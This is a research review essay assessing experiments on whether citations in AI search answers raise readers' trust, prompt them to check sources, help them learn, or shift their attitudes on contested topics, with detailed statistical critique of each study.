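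The statistical tests understate how easily chance could have produced the results. Ding and colleagues analysed about 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, but every participant gave about ten. Some people give high ratings to everything, so ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten from different people. The loss from random citations would stop being significant if two ratings by the same person had a correlation above about 0.16, while the gain from having citations would remain significant up to a correlation of about 0.44. Ding and colleagues don't report the actual correlation.

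### Social proof and anti-monitoring

Ding and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is social proof, a principle the psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized. People are more likely to do something when they see others do it, as when a diner picks the busier of two restaurants. Ding and colleagues treat a citation as a sign that an outside source endorses the answer.

If citations were convincing mainly because they are present, whatever their quality, five should be more convincing than one. Ding and colleagues expected this but didn't find it, though their experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage for five. They suggest that one well-chosen citation may be enough and that more may add little. The result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that readers notice whether an answer has sources but don't count them.

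The other explanation comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, whose account of trust Ding and colleagues describe as "anti-monitoring". To trust someone is partly to stop watching them. A customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of standing beside it and asking questions. Being able to check can still reassure a customer who never does. Ding and colleagues therefore predicted that citations would raise trust, but that people who checked them would trust the answers less.

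Both predictions held. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, and checking was correlated with lower ratings. Checking may not have caused the lower ratings, since participants chose whether to check. It also doesn't seem to have caused a lasting loss of trust, because participants' ratings of other answers didn't change significantly after a check.

Hovering over a citation is also a weak measure of monitoring, since it revealed only an address and could be accidental. Of the 101 participants who saw five citations, 59 hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Having more citations may have encouraged people to check, but it also made accidental hovers more likely. Participants checked random citations significantly less often than valid ones, although they couldn't tell the two apart until after the first hover. Some may have given up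 after seeing an irrelevant address, or this may be another chance difference that the analysis made look significant.

If citations work through anti-monitoring, where the possibility of checking reassures people, then citations that lead nowhere should lose their effect once people realize this. They should work as well as before if citations are a pure credibility cue and readers respond only to the look of a sourced answer. Ding and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no condition with citation numbers that participants knew they couldn't use.

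Political questions are where citations might affect opinions on controversial topics. Participants rated answers to these questions about 0.31 points higher than other answers. Ding and colleagues suspect that people phrase political questions to fit what they already believe, and so get answers they like. They don't report whether citations affected ratings more or less for political answers than for others.

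### The same answer with and without references

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment in which participants didn't choose the questions. In the spring of 2024, they recruited 4,927 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone saw answers to the same nine search queries. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harms of climate change.

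The answers came from Google's AI search feature, now called AI Overviews. One group of 785 people saw them with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without references, so any difference between the groups can't come from the wording. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

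References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121 points. Based on the spread of ratings in the reference group, both effects are about 0.07 standard deviations, less than half the effect in Ding and colleagues' experiment. With an effect of 0.07, the average person who saw references would give a higher rating than only about 53% of those who didn't.

In Li and Aral's main regression, the effects on trust and sharing each had less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. In a stricter check, called randomization inference, they shuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced an effect at least as large as the real one. This happened 3.0% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing, both narrowly below the usual 5% threshold. The main regression probably gives lower probabilities because it treats each person's nine ratings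 as independent, the same problem as in Ding and colleagues' analysis.

The experiment also tested social proof more directly by showing another group answers with a line stating what percentage of users had found such information helpful. Low percentages (5% to 35%) reduced trust by 0.213 points compared with high ones (65% to 95%), more than twice the effect of references. People therefore respond to other users' opinions, but this doesn't show that they read a reference as such an opinion.

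### One faulty reference

Some of the references shown to the reference group were faulty, but Li and Aral found that this made almost no difference. Answers with a faulty reference scored 0.021 points lower on trust and 0.008 points lower on willingness to share, and neither difference was significant. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", and call the effect a "veneer of rigor".

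The test was milder than this conclusion suggests. Li and Aral replaced only one reference per answer, in the answers to seven of the nine queries, and each participant saw a faulty reference in three of those seven. The faulty link was broken in five of the altered answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. The experiment therefore compares sound lists of references with lists that contain one bad reference, and it can't show that a list of only bad references would work as well.

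A non-significant difference may still be real. In the shuffling test, a drop in trust as large as 0.021 points occurred by chance about 41% of the time. This leaves enough uncertainty that the real loss could be as high as about 0.07 points, most of the 0.091 points that participants gained from having references at all. The figures are also compatible with no loss, which is the simplest reading, but they don't establish it.

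Li and Aral left two answers out of this comparison because Google's original versions were already faulty. One of them is among the best evidence for the view. It was about government policy to fight inflation, but it included policies for fighting deflation, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Everyone in the reference group saw this answer with its references, and inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly increased trust, despite the visible mismatch between question and source. Deployed systems make such mistakes often enough for the result to matter outside the laboratory.

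Most participants probably didn't notice faulty links because they didn't open them. People who saw references made only about 0.33 more clicks per page than people who saw none. Even if every extra click went to a reference, the average participant opened one on about every third page. They also spent about six seconds longer on each page, enough to look over the references but not to read the cited articles. Li and Aral checked whether people noticed problems in the first answer they saw, where they spent the most time. A faulty reference in that answer didn't significantly affect trust in it or in later answers.

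Low attention supports the idea that references work as cues, but it also limits how far the result extends. A broken link looks normal until someone clicks on it. We can't tell from the experiment how readers would react if a source card showed the name of a disreputable site beside the answer. Poor citations may make answers more convincing mainly when readers can't see what is wrong with them.

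Li and Aral's figures on clicking don't fit neatly with anti-monitoring either. Across the AI conditions, each extra point of trust went with about 0.11 more clicks per page and 1.1 fewer seconds spent on it. Li and Aral suggest that trusting readers click more quickly and think less critically, whereas Ding and colleagues found that people who trusted the answer more checked it less. The measures differ, since Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the rating scales. Trust also accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in either clicks or time.

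### Which readers and which topics

Li and Aral report that references increased trust more among people without a college degree, people who don't work in technology, and Democrats. Their counterparts (college graduates, technology workers and Republicans) trusted AI answers more in general.

This pattern suggests that references partly make up for a lack of trust in AI. O'Keefe tested a similar prediction on human speakers and found no sign that less credible speakers gained more from naming their sources. The results for frequent AI users also don't fit the pattern, since they trusted the answers more but references had about the same effect on them as on others. Li and Aral also describe running separate regressions for each group, which is a less reliable way to establish a difference than testing it directly. The results for education and party are therefore better treated as leads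 for further research.

References significantly increased trust and willingness to share for three of the nine queries: civilian oversight of the police, jobs replaced by AI, and inflation. They had no significant effect for gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy, universal health care, vaccines or climate change. Only one of the five policy questions showed a significant increase, but this does not establish that references stop working when people have strong views.

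That conclusion doesn't follow from the list. Each comparison involves about 1,600 people, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 points. If references raised trust by exactly 0.09 points on every topic, each comparison would reach significance only about one time in three. We would then expect about three significant results across the nine topics, which is what Li and Aral found.

Li and Aral tested directly whether the effect of references varied by topic. In their supplement, they compared a model in which the effect was the same for every topic with one in which it could vary. The second model fitted better for trust (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests) but not for willingness to share (p = 0.38).

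There is some evidence that references affect trust more on some topics than on others, but Li and Aral chose this test after the fact, and it doesn't identify which topics are responsible. The variation could depend on how controversial each topic is, how good each answer was, or which websites it cited. The experiment used only one answer per topic, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

### Trust ratings and attitudes

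The main objection to using these results for questions about persuasion is that both AI experiments measured trust, not attitudes. A reader can trust an answer about gun control without changing her opinion on the issue. Willingness to share doesn't measure attitudes either. People may share an answer because they find it useful or because it supports what they already thought.

The best reply draws on the human research, where experimenters did measure persuasion. The effects there and in the AI experiments look like this when expressed in the same units:

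| Comparison | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe: sources named or not | Persuasion | 0.15 |
| O'Keefe: sources named or not | Credibility | 0.34 |
| Ding and colleagues: one citation or none | Trust | 0.16 |
| Ding and colleagues: five citations or none | Trust | 0.19 |
| Li and Aral: references or none | Trust | 0.07 |
| Li and Aral: references or none | Willingness to share | 0.07 |

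In the human studies, adding sources to the same information increased both credibility and persuasion. Holders of the view can argue that it would be strange if citations in AI answers increased only credibility. They can add that cues unrelated to the quality of an argument sometimes change minds. Chaiken describes an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which speaking faster made communicators both more credible and more persuasive. The researchers found no evidence that faster speech worked by changing how well people understood the message or by disrupting their counterarguments.

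This reply makes it plausible that citations affect attitudes, but the effect is probably very small. O'Keefe's estimate for persuasion is less than half his estimate for credibility. If the same ratio applied to Li and Aral's result, references would change attitudes by about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 17,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The ratio is only a rough guide because so few studies measured credibility, and showing that trust leads to agreement would take separate evidence.

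The older research is also poorly suited to testing the claim that quality doesn't matter. Its audiences usually heard the name of a source they had reason to respect, while Ding and colleagues' participants mostly saw only a citation number. The experiments that measured persuasion therefore mainly tested good sources, and those that tested random or broken links measured only trust and willingness to share.

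## The view that citations help readers check claims and learn

Citations also let readers check an answer. If Dana doubts a figure, she can open the cited page. If two cited sources disagree, she can look into why. If she remembers which organization made a claim, she can discard it after learning that the organization is unreliable. On this view, citations mainly affect what readers know, and any change in their opinions comes from what they learn.

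Citations can help readers check claims and learn only if readers use the sources, and most don't. The best evidence that they help comes from an experiment in which researchers asked experienced readers to check a claim and gave them a tool designed for that task. In everyday use, people open very few cited pages. In the largest set of experiments on learning from AI answers, people who received links still reported shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

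### How disagreement draws attention to sources

People who read a single, consistent text tend to pay little attention to where its information came from, because they can understand the subject, such as how health insurance works, without knowing the sources. In *Readers' use of source information in text comprehension*, Braasch and colleagues (2012) gave people short news stories with two claims from different sources. Readers paid more attention to the sources, and remembered them better, when the claims contradicted each other than when they agreed.

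Suppose Dana reads that universal coverage would lower national health spending, and then reads that it would raise it. She can't consistently believe both claims, but she can believe that a health ministry made the first and an association of insurers made the second. To do that, she has to remember which organization made each claim, so the contradiction gives her a reason to learn the sources.

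Stadtler and Bromme (2014), in *The Content–Source Integration Model*, divide a reader's response to conflicting claims into stages. She first has to detect the conflict, which is harder if the claims appear far apart or if she knows little about the topic. She might then ignore it, find an explanation that reconciles the claims (perhaps the two estimates cover different years), or accept that the sources disagree. If she wants to know which claim is right, she can judge the claims themselves or judge which source is more competent and honest. Few readers can evaluate a forecast of health spending for themselves, so many can settle the question only by deciding whom to believe, and to do that they need to know who the sources are.

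This research predates AI answers, but it suggests when citations in them should help. A language model may merge two conflicting forecasts into the phrase "estimates of the cost vary", followed by two numbered markers. Dana sees no contradiction and no names, so she has no reason to think about the sources. She would probably learn more if the answer included each forecast and identified who made it, or if source cards beside the text had visibly conflicting titles. On this account, a bare citation number is the least useful display because it doesn't show her which source a claim came from.

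### An interface designed for checking

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built an interface that puts conflicting evidence in front of the reader. It works with a system that answers scientific questions from research papers, and it replaces the single jump from citation to source with a series of small steps:

1. The reader clicks a cited sentence and sees it broken into separate claims.
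2. She selects a claim and sees coloured bars that count the excerpts for and against it. The excerpts come from all the papers the answer cites, not just those attached to that sentence. The bars also separate direct evidence, meaning a paper's own results, from indirect evidence, where a paper reports someone else's results.
3. She clicks on the bars to read the excerpts.
4. She opens an excerpt in the original paper, which scrolls to the highlighted passage. An AI-written note explains how the passage relates to the claim.
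5. If the evidence is indirect, she can expand the excerpt to see passages from the papers it refers to.

The researchers tested the interface on 15 people: nine doctoral students, five medical students and one master's student. Each person used it for one ten-minute task and, for comparison, used ChatDOC for another. ChatDOC answers questions about papers and links its answers to passages in them. The researchers loaded it with the same papers the interface used.

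In each task, participants reviewed the evidence for one claim as if preparing to explain it to a colleague. One claim was about how recommendation algorithms affect users' preferences, and the other was about whether ChatGPT reduces the diversity of people's ideas. Participants then rewrote the claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A doctoral student with relevant expertise graded the rewritten claims without knowing which interface each participant had used.

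| Average result | Attribution gradients | ChatDOC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade for the rewritten claim | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Factual correctness | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specificity of the evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Quantity of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |
| Correct answers on the recall test | 51.3% | 17.3% |

Overall grades differ by about 1.2 standard deviations, far more than any effect of citations on trust in the experiments by Ding and colleagues or Li and Aral. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one for quantity of evidence, so the clearest improvement was in how accurately and precisely participants described the evidence.

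The recall results are harder to interpret. Participants saw ten pieces of evidence, three of which weren't in their sources, and said whether each had appeared there. "I don't recall" counted as wrong, and participants gave that answer 39% of the time after using the new interface and 60% after using ChatDOC. If we leave those answers out, participants were right about 85% of the time with the new interface and about 43% with ChatDOC.

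People who guessed at random between "yes" and "no" would do better than 43%. ChatDOC users most likely scored this low because they had never come across much of the evidence and said it wasn't there. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the items by using their own interface, which favoured that interface in the test. The test therefore measures what people had come across as well as what they remembered, and it doesn't measure what they would remember a week later. The researchers also asked a multiple-choice question about how well the evidence supported the claim. The scores would have been a useful check on the grades, but the results section doesn't include them.

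Eight of the rewritten claims included both supporting and contradictory evidence. Participants wrote six of these after using the new interface, and all six writers had deliberately looked at contradictory evidence. This fits the research on conflicting documents. One participant said that ChatDOC left them to think of questions from the opposing side, while the new interface made both sides easier to see. The numbers are small, but sorting evidence into "for" and "against" may help readers notice a conflict they might otherwise miss.

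These results show that how a system presents citations can greatly affect how well people understand the evidence. They don't show that citations are better than no citations, because both systems had them. The participants were also used to reading research papers, and the researchers had told them to examine the evidence. The software was too slow for a public product, and the team found some of the papers by hand. The software also searches only the papers that the answer cites, so if an answer leaves out one side of a debate, the coloured bars will too.

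### How often people open cited pages

Most people who read AI answers have no such assignment, and they seldom open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed browsing in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app that recorded the pages they visited. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with a summary (26% compared with 16%).

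The figure of 1% is approximate. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to see what each results page contained, and recorded only the first three links in each summary. If Google had changed a summary since March, or if someone clicked on the fourth link, Pew would miss the click. But when the same link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on either one as a click in the summary. These problems could change the figure somewhat but are unlikely to hide many clicks.

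The comparison between pages with and without summaries is less reliable because Google doesn't choose at random when to show a summary. It showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word and 53% of searches with ten or more words, but only 8% of those with one or two words. People who type the name of a shop usually want to visit its website, while a question may need only a sentence in reply. Some of the difference in click rates, 15% without a summary and 8% with one, could therefore come from what people were looking for.

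Figures for ChatGPT are weaker but similar. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which a link to one of the best-performing pages appeared 610,775 times and received 4,238 clicks, or 0.69%. People expect to click much more often. Press Gazette's *Unreliable AI answers are good enough for most users of platforms* reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. These percentages count people rather than clicks, so they aren't directly comparable with click rates, but the large gap is a reason to distrust surveys that ask readers whether they check sources.

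In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 226 Chrome users in the United States. People visited an outside website within five minutes of about 70% of their queries to AI chatbots, compared with about 64% of the same chatbot users' search queries. These figures seem to contradict the points above, but they include visits to any outside website, whether or not the chatbot had cited it. If someone asks ChatGPT to draft an email and then opens her inbox, that counts as a visit. Such cases may be common, since about a third of the conversations were requests to write or create something. People who are busy online also visit new sites every few minutes, whether or not they have just used a chatbot.

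The study raises the possibility that people check AI answers by running their own searches instead of using the citations. People visited 20.8 different websites on average in sessions where they used both a chatbot and a search engine, compared with 17.1 when they used only a search engine and about six when they used only a chatbot. However, checking a chatbot's answer this way would mean moving from the chatbot to a search engine. In sessions where people switched tools and never went back, Gholami and colleagues found that 60% of the switches went from search to the chatbot. This suggests that people more often end up at the AI answer than start with it and check it, though they may have switched for many other reasons.

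Researchers disagree on whether people search more or less after they start using chatbots. In a separate panel, Gholami and colleagues found that new chatbot users searched more for a short time and visited a wider range of websites for a longer time. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found a significant drop in searches in data from 2022 and 2023. Neither result shows whether people check what chatbots tell them.

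Citations may be useful even if readers rarely click them. A reader may open a source only when a claim surprises her or a lot depends on it, and checking may do the most good in those cases. But low click rates do limit the average benefit. Suppose opening a cited page raises a person's score on a knowledge test by 0.5 standard deviations. If one reader in four opens a page, the average gain is 0.125 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If one in a hundred does, the average gain is 0.005, and the experiment would need more than 600,000 people per group.

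### Learning from ChatGPT with links

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested whether people learn less from AI summaries than from web search. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total, people typically learned about a topic in one of these two ways and then wrote advice about it for someone else.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and used either Google or ChatGPT to find out how. In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and received the same information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. This ruled out differences in the quality of information each tool found. The third experiment compared ordinary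 Google results with Google's AI Overviews on how to lead a healthier life. In the fourth, other people rated the advice from the third.

People who learned from summaries consistently spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more similar to what others wrote, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. Melumad and Yun argue that a web search makes people find and combine information themselves, and that a summary takes this work away. In an earlier paper, *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), Yang, Shin and colleagues write that people learn best from searching when it makes them actively encode information, which roughly means working it into memory instead of just reading it.

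The experiment most relevant to citations used a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, it had roughly 800 participants, and about one in four clicked on at least one link. Participants with the linked summaries still reported shallower knowledge than those who used web search. Melumad told the magazine that the other experiments had the same results.

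This is good evidence that offering people links doesn't make an AI summary as educational as a web search, but much weaker evidence about what happens when people open the links. Suppose that learning from ChatGPT lowers self-rated knowledge by 0.3 standard deviations compared with search, and that opening a link eliminates this disadvantage. If only a quarter of people open one, the average disadvantage falls from 0.3 to 0.225. With around 400 people in each group, the disadvantage would probably still be statistically significant. We would therefore expect this result whether links were useless or worked perfectly for everyone who opened them.

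Researchers could test what reading the sources adds by asking a random selection of participants to open at least two before writing. Comparing participants who chose to click with those who didn't wouldn't isolate this effect, since people who click are probably more curious to begin with. The experiment wouldn't show how many people would open the sources unprompted.

Comparing AI answers with web search also doesn't show whether citations help people learn from AI answers. People who get ordinary search results usually have to open some of them to learn anything, while people who get a summary can stop reading there. AI answers might therefore teach people less than web search does, even if citations make those answers more educational than they would otherwise be. To measure the effect of citations, researchers have to compare answers with and without them, as He and Liu did, though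 they measured self-rated knowledge gain.

The topics also limit how widely the results apply. Websites about growing vegetables seldom contradict each other on anything a beginner cares about, so readers have little reason to wonder who is behind them. If Braasch and colleagues are right, people should pay more attention to sources on a question such as universal health care. Hedrih reports that the results held in later experiments on topics of high personal relevance, but a topic can matter to someone without being controversial. He also points out that the researchers paid participants regardless of the quality of their advice. Such participants may skip links they would open if the outcome affected them.

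### A student experiment with a different result

Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, found no such disadvantage for ChatGPT. They asked 20 students at a US university to learn how the internet and the power grid work. Each student used ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other, spending up to ten minutes on each. The students wrote an essay on each topic before and after learning about it. Two science teachers, who didn't know which tool the students had used, graded the essays on seven qualities, including accuracy, depth and breadth.

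The essays improved with both tools, and the final grades were similar overall. For accuracy, essays by students who used ChatGPT averaged 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for those who used Google (p = 0.04). Since Divekar and colleagues compared seven qualities, one result like this could easily occur by chance, and their test of all seven together wasn't significant. Grades for depth, the quality that most concerned Melumad and Yun, did not differ significantly.

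The student experiment's small size is probably enough to explain the disagreement. Each student used both tools, which makes the comparison more precise, but with 20 students the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, about 0.63 standard deviations of the differences between each student's two scores. The first experiment by Melumad and Yun, with 1,104 people, had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations between its groups. A modest disadvantage for ChatGPT would show up clearly in that experiment but would usually go unnoticed among 20 students. The student experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large disadvantage but provides little evidence about a small one.

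Divekar and colleagues suggest other explanations. Their participants used the tools freely and received grades from teachers. They also worked in person with a researcher present, which may have made them work harder with ChatGPT than they would have at home. They could consult their notes while writing, so the essays measured how well they gathered and organized information more than what they remembered. The task was also different, because an explanation of the power grid has to be correct and reasonably complete, while advice to a friend leaves more room for differences in originality.

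We can't tell from the experiment whether citations help, because the version of ChatGPT that students used didn't retrieve external sources and the version of Google didn't show AI answers. Students visited about five websites on average when they used Google, but did no better than with ChatGPT. This is mild evidence against the assumption that people always learn more from reading several sources than from one good explanation, at least on technical topics where the sources agree.

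### Self-rated and tested knowledge

Studies of learning from AI also have conflicting results because they measure different things. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (Guan and Wang, 2025) lists nine ways to measure what people learn from searching, including self-reports, multiple-choice questions, free recall and argumentative essays.

Melumad and Yun's finding about links was based on participants' ratings of their own knowledge. Participants also felt that they had learned less from summaries even when the facts were identical, according to New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025). They may have understood the facts less deeply, or people may judge how much they have learned by how much effort they put in, in which case working through several websites would make them feel more knowledgeable.

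Outside readers also noticed the difference in the quality of the advice, which suggests that it isn't only a feeling. But the quality of advice depends on effort as well as knowledge. Someone who feels less invested may write a short, generic message even if she knows a lot about vegetable gardens. A quiz that rewards correct answers would separate what people know from how hard they try to express it.

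Self-ratings can also make AI look better than it is. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, an article on AI and writing in higher education, describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT rated themselves as more cognitively engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional study methods. Self-rated learning was lower with AI in one body of research, and self-rated engagement was higher with AI in another, so we can't correct for the error by assuming that people always overestimate or always underestimate what they get from AI.

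Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, measured performance with scored tasks instead of self-ratings. They randomly assigned 96 vocational students to use generative AI, web search or both, and tracked their eye movements to see how long they looked at evidence about sources. The researchers told all the students to verify their answers. Students who used only AI finished fastest and trusted their tool most, but they spent less of their time looking at source evidence and made fewer attempts to check one source against another. Those who used both tools looked at source evidence most and scored highest on a second, similar task.

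Across the experiment, students who spent more of their time on source evidence scored higher, even after adjustment for the tools they used and their previous experience. The same was true of students who checked sources against each other. Trust had no such link with scores. We would expect this if people learn from checking sources but not from trusting an answer.

More able students may both check sources more and do better on tests, so the link between the two needn't be causal. Students also kept the same tools during the second task, which tested, among other things, whether they could reapply skills such as verifying sources and comparing evidence. Those who are good at checking sources will score well on such a test, so their scores are weaker evidence that they learned more about the subject.

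For controversial topics, a good test would include questions about who made each claim, because research on conflicting documents predicts that readers will remember this when sources disagree. Kambhamettu and colleagues used a similar recall test, but they asked whether a piece of evidence had appeared, not which paper it came from. A reader who remembers that "a study found higher costs" has learned something, but she can judge the finding much better if she also remembers that insurers paid for the study.

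### Poor displays as an explanation for low use

Kambhamettu and colleagues answer the objection that few people open sources by arguing that ordinary citations are badly designed. They draw on information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information with animals looking for food. According to the theory, people follow a trail if there are signs that it leads to something worth having and the trip is short. A number in brackets gives readers almost no sign of what the source contains. If they click anyway, they may have to search a long document for the relevant passage, then find that it only refers to another document. Readers who ignore such links may therefore be using their time sensibly.

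Their own experiment offers some support, since people who wanted to examine the evidence clearly preferred tools that showed them what they would find. With the new interface, participants opened a median of 20 excerpts from the original papers during a ten-minute task. With the comparison system, they mostly ignored the ordinary citation links in the answer and went straight to ChatDOC, which could take them to a relevant passage. On average, they rated every feature of the new interface at 6 or more out of 7 for usefulness, and ChatDOC's features below 5.

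Data from Pew Research Center are consistent with this. On pages with an AI summary, people clicked on ordinary results eight times as often as on links in the summary. Ordinary results come with a title and a description, so readers can more easily guess what they will find. But a results page usually has more ordinary results than summary links, and someone who has already decided to read a full article may skip the summary, so the design of the links is only one possible reason for the gap.

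Designers can also argue that clicks are the wrong measure. If a source card shows the passage that supports a claim, the reader can check the claim without opening the page, so a low click rate might mean that the display is working well. This is a fair point about cards that contain the relevant evidence, but it doesn't apply to citations that show only a number.

The follow-up to He and Liu's experiment is less encouraging for designers, because participants opened few pages even when source cards were in view. The displays made sources easier to see but did not show where they disagreed or which passage supported a claim, so a design that did might help more. The participants also had less reason to check sources, since they were writing a short essay. Kambhamettu and colleagues had trained their participants to use the interface and then asked them to review the evidence for a specific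 claim.

Poor displays therefore probably discourage people who already want to check an answer, and better ones can help those people understand the evidence. There is much less reason to think that a better display would make uninterested readers start checking. To test that, researchers would have to give the new kind of interface to ordinary people who have their own questions and are not told to look at the sources.

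## The view that content and prior beliefs matter more than citations

Most people who read an AI answer never open its sources, so on a contested issue, what the answer says may matter far more than its links. Good arguments for universal health care might persuade a reader with no firm view on it, with or without citations. A reader who firmly opposes it might distrust a favourable answer even if it cites a dozen government reports.

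Small studies of trust suggest that readers care more about whether an answer fits their beliefs than whether it has citations. Much larger persuasion experiments show that the content of AI messages changes attitudes, and that messages containing many factual claims often change them most. But those experiments didn't vary citations, so they can't show that citations have no effect.

### Partisan answers with and without citations

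*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) describes an experiment that varied whether answers had citations and how well they fit participants' beliefs. The researchers set up six versions of ChatGPT. Two answered as a liberal Democrat, two as a moderate independent, and two as a conservative Republican. In each pair, one version included three citations and the other none. Each participant saw six screenshots, one from each version and each on a different topic: health care, the environment, gun laws, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, abortion or immigration.

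The analysis covers 35 liberals and 31 conservatives. The researchers left out moderates because they couldn't tell which answers would challenge a moderate's beliefs. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their performance trust (whether the chatbot seems reliable and competent) and moral trust (whether it seems ethical, open and well-meaning).

Answers that confirmed readers' beliefs scored 0.55 points higher for performance trust and 0.97 points higher for moral trust than answers that challenged those beliefs. Citations had no significant effect on either kind of trust, and their effect didn't differ significantly between confirming and challenging answers.

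Moderate answers did about as well as agreeable ones, scoring 0.56 and 0.85 points above the challenging answers. So participants seem to have marked down answers from the other side more than they rewarded answers from their own. An AI system that presents several viewpoints, like the one in the follow-up to He and Liu's experiment, may largely avoid this penalty. The gap in moral trust also partly follows from what the researchers asked, since someone who thinks abortion is wrong will probably rate a chatbot that defends it as less ethical.

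The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect of citations. Each person saw only one challenging answer with citations and one without, and the main estimate compares those two. If one person's ratings typically vary by about a point, the standard error is about 0.17 points, and the effect had to be at least about half a point for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling all six answers would lower that minimum to about 0.28 points. Li and Aral found a significant effect on trust for only one of their five policy questions and estimated the average effect of references at 0.09 points.

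Citations were also unlikely to help because participants saw the answers as screenshots. They couldn't click the citations to check the sources, or feel reassured that they could. The chatbots wrote the cited and uncited answers separately, so the answers differed in wording as well as in citations.

The researchers suggest that readers who don't value a source may reject it along with the answer, or that citations can't shift strongly held views. They prefer the second explanation because citations made no significant difference to any type of answer, but low statistical power would produce the same pattern. The experiment also measured trust, not attitudes to the six topics, so it can't show whether citations changed anyone's mind.

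### Factual and subjective questions

Readers may want sources for some questions and not others. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers to compare pairs of AI answers. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents, and the other on partly relevant documents or none. Workers said which they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with one of three explanations: a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to a passage, or a note on whether the answer left out important aspects of the topic.

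Across 300 comparisons, workers chose the better answer 84 times without explanations and 165 times with them. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 23 of 100 comparisons with lists of passages, 27 of 100 with linked statements, and 19 of 100 with notes about coverage.

These effects are much larger than those in other studies of citations, partly because the researchers added sources to the better answer and also attached a warning to the worse one, for example that it had no traceable origin. Commercial systems seldom put such warnings on unsourced answers, so citations probably have a smaller effect in ordinary use.

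Workers' comments suggest that the importance of citations depends on the type of question. Some said they couldn't verify figures without citations on factual questions, but workers tended to dismiss sources on subjective ones, and one wrote that sources "are not needed for subjective questions".

The only evidence for this difference is in the comments. Łajewska and Balog mostly chose factual questions to test sources, and used complex or controversial ones to test notes about coverage, so they didn't measure whether the same kind of citation has less effect on subjective questions. Six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the comparisons, so a few people's habits could have shaped the results.

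One opinion-based question was about the best Marvel film. Few people would want evidence for that, but a question about universal health care involves both values and facts. A reader might see no point in a citation for the claim that health care is a right, but still want one for a figure on waiting times. If so, the effect of citations would depend more on which sentences they support than on the topic.

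### Summaries that argue for one side

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured attitudes as well as trust. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results (four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral) in random order. The control group saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary that emphasized either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

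Participants then rated the topic on three six-point scales, such as one from harmful to beneficial. People who saw a benefit summary rated it 0.38 points more favourably than the control group, and people who saw a harm summary rated it 0.40 points less favourably. The two groups' ratings therefore differed by about half a standard deviation, although both summaries were based on the same search results.

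The table gives the shift towards the summary's side, in standard deviations, compared with seeing no summary.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Behavioural intentions | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The benefit summaries had no significant effect on intentions or policy support, while all three effects of the harm summaries were significant.

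The summaries contained only information already in the search results, and participants spent about as long on the page with or without a summary. The shifts therefore seem to come from selecting and condensing one side of the evidence, not from giving readers facts that the control group lacked.

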